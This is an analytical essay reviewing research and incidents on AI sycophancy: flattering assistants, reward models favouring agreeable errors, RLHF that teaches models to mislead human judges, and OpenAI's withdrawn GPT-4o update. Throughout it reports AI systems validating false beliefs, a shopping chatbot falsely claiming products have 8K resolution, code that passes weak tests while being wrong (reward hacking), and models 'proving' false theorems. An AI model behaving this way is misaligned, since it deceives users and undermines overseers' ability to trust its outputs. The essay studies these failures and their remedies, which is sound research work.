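In the longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics chosen because agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. If people learned to see the sycophantic assistant's flaws through use, their ratings of it should have fallen relative to ratings of the other assistants.

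People did not tire of the flattering assistant over three weeks, which is long enough for them to have noticed if they had, though short for problems in a friendship to develop. They felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, and throughout the study they found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral or challenging assistant did. They were also more willing to act on its advice. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

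### Ratings after users have acted

Experiments can't easily follow people until a piece of advice fails, but usage records sometimes include that moment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using AI models to classify them so that nobody had to read users' messages. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgments to Claude, or that the user would hand over personal decisions, such as what to text a former partner.

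These categories are broader than sycophancy, but the researchers found that sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude might distort beliefs, well ahead of inventing facts. The beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, as in the man's question about his sister.

The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all subject areas, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This fits the experiments on preference, and these people were using the assistant for their own purposes.

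Once there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. When users had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs up stayed above average. Some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still expressed the belief and showed no regret. When users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted, the share was well below average. In the summaries, which paraphrase what users said, they say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of them blamed the assistant outright.

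So advice seekers sometimes learn how the advice turned out, trace the outcome to the assistant and penalize the assistant for it. A text to a former partner can get a hostile reply the same evening, so it is more like the programmer's test order than a decision to keep one's distance from a sister. A belief about what another person secretly thinks gets no such feedback, and someone who holds it firmly can read almost any reaction as confirmation.

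However, the low ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected, and they can't be used to estimate how many people who sent such messages regretted them. People whose messages were well received had no reason to return and complain, and others may have regretted theirs without telling Claude. The same problem affects the third category, outsourced moral judgments. Ratings there were also low after signs of harm, but the researchers found no such cases in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, so the ratings may come from a handful of people.

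In that ordinary sample, 0.018% of conversations contained signs that a user had acted against their values, and 0.048% contained signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief. Sharma, McCain and colleagues regard both figures as lower bounds. They could see only one conversation at a time, so they don't know whether the users who regretted their actions stopped asking Claude for advice or kept asking. Premise 3 depends on what those users did next, and nobody in these studies has followed the same people from the advice to its consequences and then to their next choice of assistant.

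### Friends, partners and wanted comfort

The argument so far assumes the advice seeker hears only from a chatbot, but most people also hear from others. The man's wife, mother or sister may tell him he is being ridiculous. If people around the user correct him, premise 3 overstates how little he learns.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that, over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one did. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral one, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70.

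The subtler risk is that people still spend time with friends and family but stop talking to them about their problems. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants and then thought about talking it over with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough. Both effects were small, and they were stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

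Friends don't always correct people either. They usually hear only one side, and people say they want understanding and recognition from them. The man's sister is best placed to correct him because she was at the dinner, but he is now avoiding her with the assistant's approval. People who quarrel with someone they live with can't avoid hearing the other side for long, so bad advice about a spouse should come to light sooner than bad advice about a distant sibling, a former friend or a colleague who has left.

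Another objection is that the person seeking advice may not need correcting. A woman whose father has just died might ask an assistant whether she visited him often enough. If she did, saying so isn't sycophancy. If she could have visited a little more, a kind friend might still tell her that she did well by him, and few people would want her to get outcome feedback. According to Premise 3, users like her are misled without knowing it, which is a strange way to describe comfort that she asked for and that hurts nobody.

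This objection holds for some conversations, though nobody has counted how many. It is weaker for quarrels, because the comfort is unfair to someone who isn't present. It also applies more to acknowledging feelings than to judging who is right. The assistant can truthfully tell the man that it hurts when a sister is cold to him without telling him that she is childish, which it can't verify.

Cinoo Lee, a psychologist on the *Science* study, made a similar suggestion in an Associated Press report that ScienceAlert republished. Lee imagined an AI that validates how the user feels and also asks what the other person might be feeling, or that tells the user to close the chat and talk in person. Such an assistant could still make people feel understood, which was the main attraction in the choice study. It would also send the man to the one person whose reaction could show him whether the advice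 was good. None of these experiments let people choose between that assistant and the flattering one.

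## How users' reactions change the models that are built

Suppose the man with the sister gives a thumbs-up to the reply that took his side, and the programmer cancels her subscription over the second double charge. According to premise 4, reactions like these shape which models companies build and which survive.

Users' reactions can change models through revenue and ratings. Companies gain or lose revenue when users switch products. They can also use ratings to compare two versions of a model, or in preference training. Other influences depend less on users. Automated checkers score some answers without using anyone's opinion, and developers can release, change or withdraw a model regardless of its ratings. One user's rating could therefore affect many later conversations or none.

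### What preference data rewards

The effect of ratings depends on what people's preferred answers have in common. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from these comparisons. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

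No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Even agreement with the user's beliefs, one of the better predictors, affected people's choices only slightly, though training can amplify a small preference.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for replies that convincingly agreed with a mistaken user and replies that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts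 for its high score.

Crowd workers also mostly chose the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so the replies weren't flattering them. They sometimes picked wrong answers because those answers were convincing, which means raters could reward agreeable errors even if no user wanted validation.

Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with it, Claude 2's feedback became more biased toward what users liked, and the model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes about poems less often and contained fewer wrong answers that matched the user's guess. Claude 2 was sycophantic before this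 stage of training, so the reward model may have mostly failed to remove the sycophancy rather than created it.

The researchers began each conversation shown to the reward model with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. The same reward model then gave higher scores to less sycophantic replies. Developers can therefore change which replies training rewards without collecting new ratings.

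Later work has explained when a lean in the ratings makes a model more sycophantic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sums up the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived as a covariance between agreement and reward, measured over the answers the model already gives. Let $p$ be the share of those answers that agree with the user, and let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ be the average scores of agreeing and other answers. As the strength of training $\beta$ rises from zero, the share of agreeing answers initially changes at the rate

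$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

In the earlier example, with a score gap of 0.41 and $p = 0.5$, the rate is 0.10, which matches the rise in agreement from 50% to about 60% at $\beta = 1$. The calculation applies to each prompt separately, so ratings could make a model agree more about quarrels and less about code in the same training run, as long as what it learns from one kind of prompt doesn't affect its responses to the other.

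Shapira and colleagues also describe a correction that stops agreement from rising during training while changing the resulting model as little as possible. A company that knows its raters favor agreement therefore doesn't have to train that preference into its model.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that Claude conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions got more thumbs up than average. In high-risk subject areas, these conversations also tended to be more common in months when the area was more popular. The researchers caution that other differences between subject areas could explain this, so it doesn't show that users came for the validation.

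### More approval without more correctness

Users' approval ought to be a better training signal for checkable work, since someone who can run a program should reject a broken one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. They used it to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to solve programming problems, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. The researchers knew the right answers, and for programs they could run a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

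No large enough collection of human ratings existed for the programming problems, so the researchers built a substitute. People in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between judges.

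After the model was trained, judges approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Judges also approved its answers about passages more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 points depending on the reward model, again with almost no gain in correctness.

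Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so the judges had to rely on their tests.

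The experiment weakens the case that checking protects programmers. It suggests that $q$, the chance that a user notices an error and blames the assistant for it, can fall while the task stays the same, because training on the checks people usually make produces errors that those checks miss.

Wen and colleagues weren't studying flattery, though. Their judges had no theory of their own for the model to agree with, as the programmer did about the payment company. The models were also small and are now old. And the judges had only ten minutes to find a mistake. The programmer's patch will stay in use much longer, and customers will eventually double-click, which may expose a mistake in it.

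### When a program does the scoring

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. These models got more answers right and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

A developer might train an assistant to repair thousands of broken web shops, each with a hidden test that places an order and counts the charges. A request might include the shop owner's confident but mistaken theory about her payment company. A patch based on that theory would fail the test, so training would discourage the assistant from going along with her mistake even if she never complained.

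But the test scores only the patch. The assistant would get the same reward if it fixed the double-click and still told the owner that she was right about the payment company. Automated checkers stop the user's approval from affecting the score for the part of the answer they check, but the rest can still be flattering.

The checker also tests only part of what the owner wants. She wants the shop to charge every customer once, but the test checks only whether one particular order produces one charge, so some wrong programs will pass. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are right and pass, and 90% are wrong, but one in twenty of the wrong ones passes by luck or because the test is weak. Then 4.5 wrong programs pass for every 10 right ones. Training makes both kinds more common at the same rate because they get the same score, so a model that ends up passing every time could still be wrong about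 31% of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone for this to happen, and more varied tests reduce it.

A weak checker also makes the remaining errors harder for the user to find, because they have already passed the kind of test she would probably run.

For questions like the one the man asked about his sister, developers can still measure how often a model takes the user's side when it shouldn't, and refuse to release a model that does it too often. This measures flattery directly, without tracking what happens to the user afterward.

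### Ratings given after the consequences

If seeing outcomes reduces users' demand for flattering answers, ratings given after the outcome should train a more honest model than ratings given immediately. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, mainly with a chatbot that advised shoppers. The customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot could see a table of the three products' features.

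The researchers scored each decision by its true value to the customer. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. A larger AI model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 judgments for training. In one version of the training, the simulated customer judged the chatbot as soon as she had decided. In the other, she first learned how her purchase had turned out.

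When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, it falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together, and in the same example it said that none of the products had 8K resolution.

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the products, and $U(s,z)$ the value of whatever she then does. In simplified form, the two ratings are

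$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,U(s,z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,z)$$

Here $b(s \mid z)$ is what the customer believes about the products, which the chatbot can influence. $P(s)$ is the probability of each state according to a source that the conversation doesn't affect. Suppose no television has 8K resolution, but the chatbot lies and the customer becomes 90% sure that one does, so she buys it. At that moment the purchase looks worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ to her, but in hindsight it is worth −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth if she rates the chatbot immediately, but a lower one if she rates it in hindsight.

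An AI model simulated the outcomes without seeing the conversation, so nobody had to live with a bad television. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead, since nothing the chatbot says can change the simulated outcomes.

Two hundred people then shopped with the finished chatbots and rated them out of five, once right after deciding and once after learning whether the product met their needs. Buyers could return the product at the end, which showed whether they regretted the purchase.

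| Ratings used in training | Rating at once | Rating after outcome | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The shoppers could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. A company that compared their ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

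This is the most direct test of the argument's mechanism inside training, but the training used only simulated customers, and people judged only the finished chatbots. The false claims resemble agreeable errors because they matched what customers hoped to hear, but no customer was defending a theory or justifying their side of a quarrel. Hindsight ratings reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a separate benchmark, models trained only on shopping scored 70.0% for sycophancy after immediate ratings and 66.7% after hindsight ratings, compared with 68.5% before either.

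People who bought nothing got no further information before their second rating. The man who keeps his distance from his sister is in a similar position.

A simulation could, in principle, give training the missing outcome by predicting how the sister would have taken an apology. The simulator had a table of facts about televisions, but for the sister it would have only her brother's account and whatever it had learned about families in general. Training would no longer reward the assistant for telling him that she was childish, but the assistant might learn the wrong lesson about when to recommend an apology.

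### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Companies seldom explain how they use user ratings in training. OpenAI did so after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model flatter users so openly that the company withdrew the update within days.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. However, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI didn't report a test of the thumbs signal alone, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

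Clicks may not have been the only user signal in GPT-4o's training. A Wall Street Journal article quoted on a personal blog, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes training on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these signals reportedly improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. This resembles what Wen and colleagues found, but the account is second-hand and comes from unnamed people.

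Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare the ratings and usage of people given the new version with everyone else's, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that people returned more often to the version that won these tests, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

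OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already forbade this behavior. According to the passage Fortune quoted, the assistant exists to help users and not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time". Such a rule has little effect if nobody measures whether the model follows it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

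Users could see the flattery in the replies and rejected it without having to wait for the consequences of bad advice. This counts against a strict version of the argument, in which only feedback on outcomes limits flattery. But, as with the complaints about Claude Code, objecting to gushing does nothing about an assistant that quietly accepts a wrong diagnosis.

The A/B tests may have missed the problem because compliments that please at first become tiresome with repetition. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that becomes tiresome. It would do less in the man's case, since two months later he still remembers feeling understood, and a long-term rating reflects hindsight only if the user has learned the outcome.

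The company also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. At least in principle, that gives developers' judgment more weight relative to users' ratings.

### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Users protested on X under the tag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Nearly half of the posts about work also expressed attachment.

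These posts are poor evidence of how many people wanted GPT-4o, because they came from only 381 accounts and the tag attracted people who already wanted to keep it. They also don't show that the protesters wanted sycophancy. Some had built creative work around the model's habits. Others objected to losing the choice of model, and posts that called the removal coercive used the language of rights more often. One user didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". A warm assistant that disagreed politely might have satisfied that person.

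OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before the protests, so the protesters were not defending it. People can dislike an effusive model and still miss a milder one that was warmer than its successor.

The dispute continued until OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the tag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posters gave reasons similar to those Lai found, and many doubted that the replacements were adequate. They also had a new complaint, that OpenAI had begun switching some emotional conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune days before the retirement, wrote that users were revolting partly over the new model's colder personality.

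Lai and Wu both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, where unhappy customers leave, and voice, where they complain. Leaving did little for users who loved GPT-4o, because no competitor could sell them the same model. They had to complain to the company that was removing it.

OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It cited changes to personality, support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This clearly supports premise 4, since users' reactions to one model changed its successors. But OpenAI didn't say that the new models agree with users more, and a model can become warmer without agreeing more.

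Developers' judgment limited how much users' reactions changed the models. OpenAI had described lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Wu also quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI carried some of the traits users loved into later models, but it still retired GPT-4o against their wishes.

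OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share understates how much people wanted the model, because The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Many of the other subscribers may have stayed with the default without comparing the two. Even so, a small group of users with strong feelings wasn't enough to keep the model available.

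### Who pays for a shared model

If people who use an assistant for code share a model with people who ask it for advice, and the company needs the coders' money, the coders might protect the advice seekers from flattery. In the earlier model of a shared assistant, 20% of the influence was enough for coders to have this effect. But influence can mean very different things in different channels.

Suppose an AI company's users are 10 programmers who each pay $200 a month and 1,000 people who mostly want advice, 50 of whom pay $20 a month. The programmers provide two thirds of the revenue but make up 1% of the users. They can keep the model candid for everyone if the company picks the version that earns the most, but they have almost no influence if it picks the version with the most thumbs up and everyone rates equally often.

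OpenAI relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in the GPT-4o update. In its account of the update, the company doesn't mention weighting any of them by what users paid. The new training signal also came from clicks. Revenue from coding may have influenced other decisions, but it didn't prevent this update.

Revenue can be hard to interpret even when a company watches it closely. Wu cites estimates by the research firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, and reached a then-record $20.3 million that month. A launch brings publicity and new abilities along with a new personality, so the rise doesn't show which of them people paid for. OpenAI's 2026 figure for GPT-4o counts users, not revenue. Measuring how strongly coders discipline a model would require revenue by type of use and the reasons customers left.

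Coders' reactions can also influence only the model they use. Software companies often use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their programs send requests directly. Wu reports that OpenAI offered the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o there alongside dated versions that don't change, the latest from November 2024. A company that built its coding tool on a dated version would not have received the April 2025 update, so it had no bad results to complain about. ChatGPT's users received the flattering update without such complaints to protect them.

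A single model can also treat users differently. OpenAI now lets them choose a base style such as Friendly, and a developer can retrain a model on one kind of conversation, as Anthropic did with conversations about relationships. Either method could make an assistant franker or more flattering about quarrels without changing how it writes code. If companies use these methods to give each group the kind of replies it rates highly, the programmer's cancellation could make the coding assistant stricter but leave the replies to the man with the sister unchanged.

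## Difficulty of checking and emotional charge as separate causes

The argument predicts flattery when answers are hard to check and users have strong feelings about them. The man's question about his sister meets both conditions, and the programmer's question about double charges meets neither. If an assistant flattered him and corrected her, the reason could be that he can't check the answer, that he cares more about being right, or that flattery occurs only when both conditions are met. Tasks that meet only one condition can separate these explanations.

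| | Little emotional charge | Strong emotional charge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Work out a tax bill from published rates. Either cause alone predicts little flattery. | Tell a student whether the exam answer she lost marks for was right. Difficulty of checking alone predicts little flattery, and emotional charge alone predicts a lot. |
| Hard to check | Forecast the stock market three years ahead. Difficulty of checking alone predicts a lot of flattery, and emotional charge alone predicts little. | Say who was at fault in a family quarrel. Either cause alone predicts a lot. |

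A comparison of coding with relationship advice uses only the top left and bottom right cells, where both causes predict the same thing.

In the replicator model, the two causes were $q$, the chance that a user notices an error and blames the assistant, and $v$, the pleasure of agreement. Strong feelings don't always make $v$ large. Someone frightened by a lump in her neck may have stronger feelings than the man has about his sister, but she doesn't want to hear that her fear is justified. The student and the man do want one particular answer.

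### Flattery by topic in Claude conversations

The most direct evidence on how sycophancy varies by topic comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic selected about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It rated Claude sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

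The most informative topics are those that are hard to check but less personal, such as careers and money. Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of their rates. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, and ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that they were three times as common as spirituality, which would put spirituality at about 4%. The average rate for everything else is then

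$$\frac{9 - 0.12 \times 25 - 0.04 \times 38}{0.84} \approx 5\%$$

Career questions made up 26% of the total. Claude's rate of flattery on them could be as high as 17%, but only if it never flattered anyone about health, money, law or children. The Diff's *The secret demand map*, a guide to the study for startup founders, gives a rate of 2.9% for health, the lowest of the nine topics. That figure is second-hand, though it fits the arithmetic.

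People often can't check advice about careers or health. Someone who turns down a job never sees how it would have gone, and many symptoms clear up whatever the advice was. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so they couldn't check its answers with one either. If difficulty of checking alone caused flattery, Claude would have flattered people about their careers and health nearly as often as about their partners, but it evidently didn't.

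This doesn't prove that emotional charge is responsible. Medicine also has textbooks, which the model has read and developers can use to test it, while no textbook covers the quarrel over the birthday dinner. A patient may be unable to check an answer that her doctor or Claude's developer could check easily, and the developer's ability to check may be why the assistant is honest with her.

The high rate of sycophancy in conversations about spirituality may not show that difficulty of checking matters, even though nobody can check a tarot reading. According to ThePrint, the sycophancy in those conversations included Claude acting as a fortune teller and giving the predictions people hoped for. A person who asks for a horoscope may want a performance, which a grader could easily mistake for flattery.

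Anthropic's figures measure sycophancy in one company's assistant. They don't show whether users wanted sycophancy, and they include no coding conversations to compare with the advice conversations. The grader was an older Claude model, which might share some of the tendencies it was grading, although the company's researchers checked a small sample of its judgments by hand.

### Pushback and longer conversations

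Anthropic has another explanation for the relationship figure, which is that users push back more often on this topic. They did so in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The company suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral when it has only one side of the story and the user objects.

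The extra pushback accounts for very little of the difference, however. Six more conversations with pushback in every hundred, each adding 9 percentage points to the chance of sycophancy, raise the rate by about half a point. The gap between relationships and the average of the other topics is about 18 points. Even if every user with a relationship question had pushed back, a rate of 18% would still be below the 25% that the grader found. (The figures don't fit together perfectly, since rates of 18% and 9% should average to about 10% and not 9%, so the company may have calculated them in different ways.)

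Pushback may still matter more in relationship conversations if it takes a more persuasive form there. When the programmer objects to an answer, she can paste in an error message, which gives the assistant a good reason to change its answer. The man can only add more of his own account, and Anthropic found that a lot of one-sided detail was one of the things that made Claude give in.

The length of the conversations could explain more. ThePrint reports that relationship conversations averaged 22 turns, while those about parenting averaged fewer than seven. Suppose the risk of sycophancy is the same in every turn, and that 25% of 22-turn conversations contain some. The share for seven-turn conversations would then be

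$$1 - 0.75^{7/22} \approx 9\%$$

The rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations could be high partly because they were longer, which gave Claude more chances to be sycophantic. But length is related to emotional charge, because people who want a particular verdict probably keep arguing until they get it.

Parents pushed back in only 7.9% of their conversations, although ThePrint reports that 82% of parenting questions were high-stakes. A parent who asks how to get a baby to sleep usually isn't defending a judgment, so caring a great deal about the answer doesn't lead to an argument.

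### Retraining on relationships

Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to invent conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies for each one, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behavior. The grading did not use users' ratings.

The company tested the newer models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback buttons, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It presented the earlier replies to each new model as the model's own. This makes the test harder, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across the other guidance topics, even though the new training data covered only relationships.

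In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another conversation, unrelated to relationships, a user wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Claude Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

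If training on one topic reduced flattery on the others, that is a problem for the argument's conclusion, which assumes that flattery can rise on some topics without rising on the rest. The model of a shared assistant would then fit better, and advice seekers' reactions would affect the programmer's answers too. But all the topics in the test were forms of personal advice, and Anthropic didn't report whether the models also became franker about code. Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new data, because many things change between versions and it had no version trained without that data. It chose conversations in which older models had failed, so the improvement might be smaller in ordinary ones.

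### The same pressure in different fields

Sycophancy is difficult to compare between fields partly because it is easier to spot in some than in others. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, notes that researchers can check a mathematical answer against a known solution but have nothing similar for questions about people. Different rates of sycophancy in two fields may therefore reflect different standards.

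*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark, removes some of these differences. It contains 500 AI-written scenarios in which a simulated user sends an assistant five messages. The user follows a plan for pressuring the assistant but reacts to its replies. The 390 scenarios that test sycophancy are spread almost evenly across six fields, with the same conversation length and the same mix of stakes and user persistence in each. The scoring also separates agreement from empathy, so an assistant loses no points for acknowledging that a user feels humiliated, as long as it doesn't accept the false belief that got him laughed at.

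The eight models the researchers tested tended to give in under sustained pressure. When instructed to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive instead. Ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer failures, because the scenarios are meant to provoke them. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and, if only one had made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one.

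The simulated user never runs a test or sees a result, so her ability to check can't influence the replies. If an assistant holds its position more firmly on science than on family quarrels under this kind of pressure, it must be because it knows the facts or because earlier training rewarded it for getting them right.

Questions about work can be very personal, so sorting scenarios by field doesn't separate them by emotional charge. In one example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a team lead suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. In another, an employee anxious about a performance review wants to justify manipulating test data. These people want a verdict as much as the man with the sister does. Career questions may have produced less flattery from Claude than relationship questions because many of them are about whether to take a job or how to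 negotiate a salary.

Sycophancy rates can vary widely within a single field. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports a rate of 16.6% on medical questions about epidemiology and risk factors, and 1.8% to 5.5% in other medical categories. In longer conversations, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had about 16 times the odds of producing it, while a model one standard deviation more prone had 5.6 times the odds. A patient can't test a claim about risk by watching her own health, since most people with a risk factor stay well for years. Difficulty of checking could therefore explain the high rate on those questions, but the models may also have learned such facts less well.

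The same study found that the odds of sycophancy were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. A user's claimed status can therefore also lead models to agree, though it belongs to neither cause in the table.

Legal questions seem to be harder for models than medical ones. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on a set of legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on a set of medical questions as researchers added more misleading authority to the prompt. Both sets had correct answers and neither was emotional, so emotional charge can't explain the difference. But the models were much worse at law even with the least misleading material, and an assistant that doesn't know the answer has less basis for rejecting a confident source.

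Legal questions are more like the man's when real clients ask them. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models in simulated consultations and compares their advice with court records. Models often accepted the client's version of events and used their knowledge of the law to support it. Their advice could look successful because it answered the client's questions and sounded expert. Only the court record showed what the client had left out, much as the sister could report that her brother had missed last year's dinner too.

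*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) measured how often AI tutors went along with students' misconceptions, and found rates of 17.5% in chemistry, 16.9% in economics and 10.4% in biology. The rates for chemistry and economics were almost the same, although chemistry has firmer answers. The differences between subjects are also hard to interpret because the AI judges disagreed about many replies, up to 15.2% of them in economics. Much of the disagreement was about replies that mixed sympathy with partial correction.

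### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics should have the least sycophancy of any field because both causes are weak there. A proof is right or wrong, few people have strong feelings about it, and a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in its language.

Models still often "prove" false statements when someone asks them to. Petrov and colleagues tested this in 2025 with theorems they had altered to be false. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which presents AI tools for economic theorists, the strongest model in that test "proved" the false theorems about 29% of the time, and attempts to fix the problem reduced it but did not eliminate it. Newer models may do better.

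*QEDBENCH* (2026) gives examples of such failures. One problem asked for a proof of a theorem about the lowest-weight way to connect all the points in a network, but the theorem was false in one direction. Human graders gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 zero because it had made up facts to support the false part. GPT-5 Pro noticed that the theorem was false but then offered a proof of a different false claim. Given another false statement, a version of OpenAI's o3 model worked out everything needed to disprove it, then concluded that it was true.

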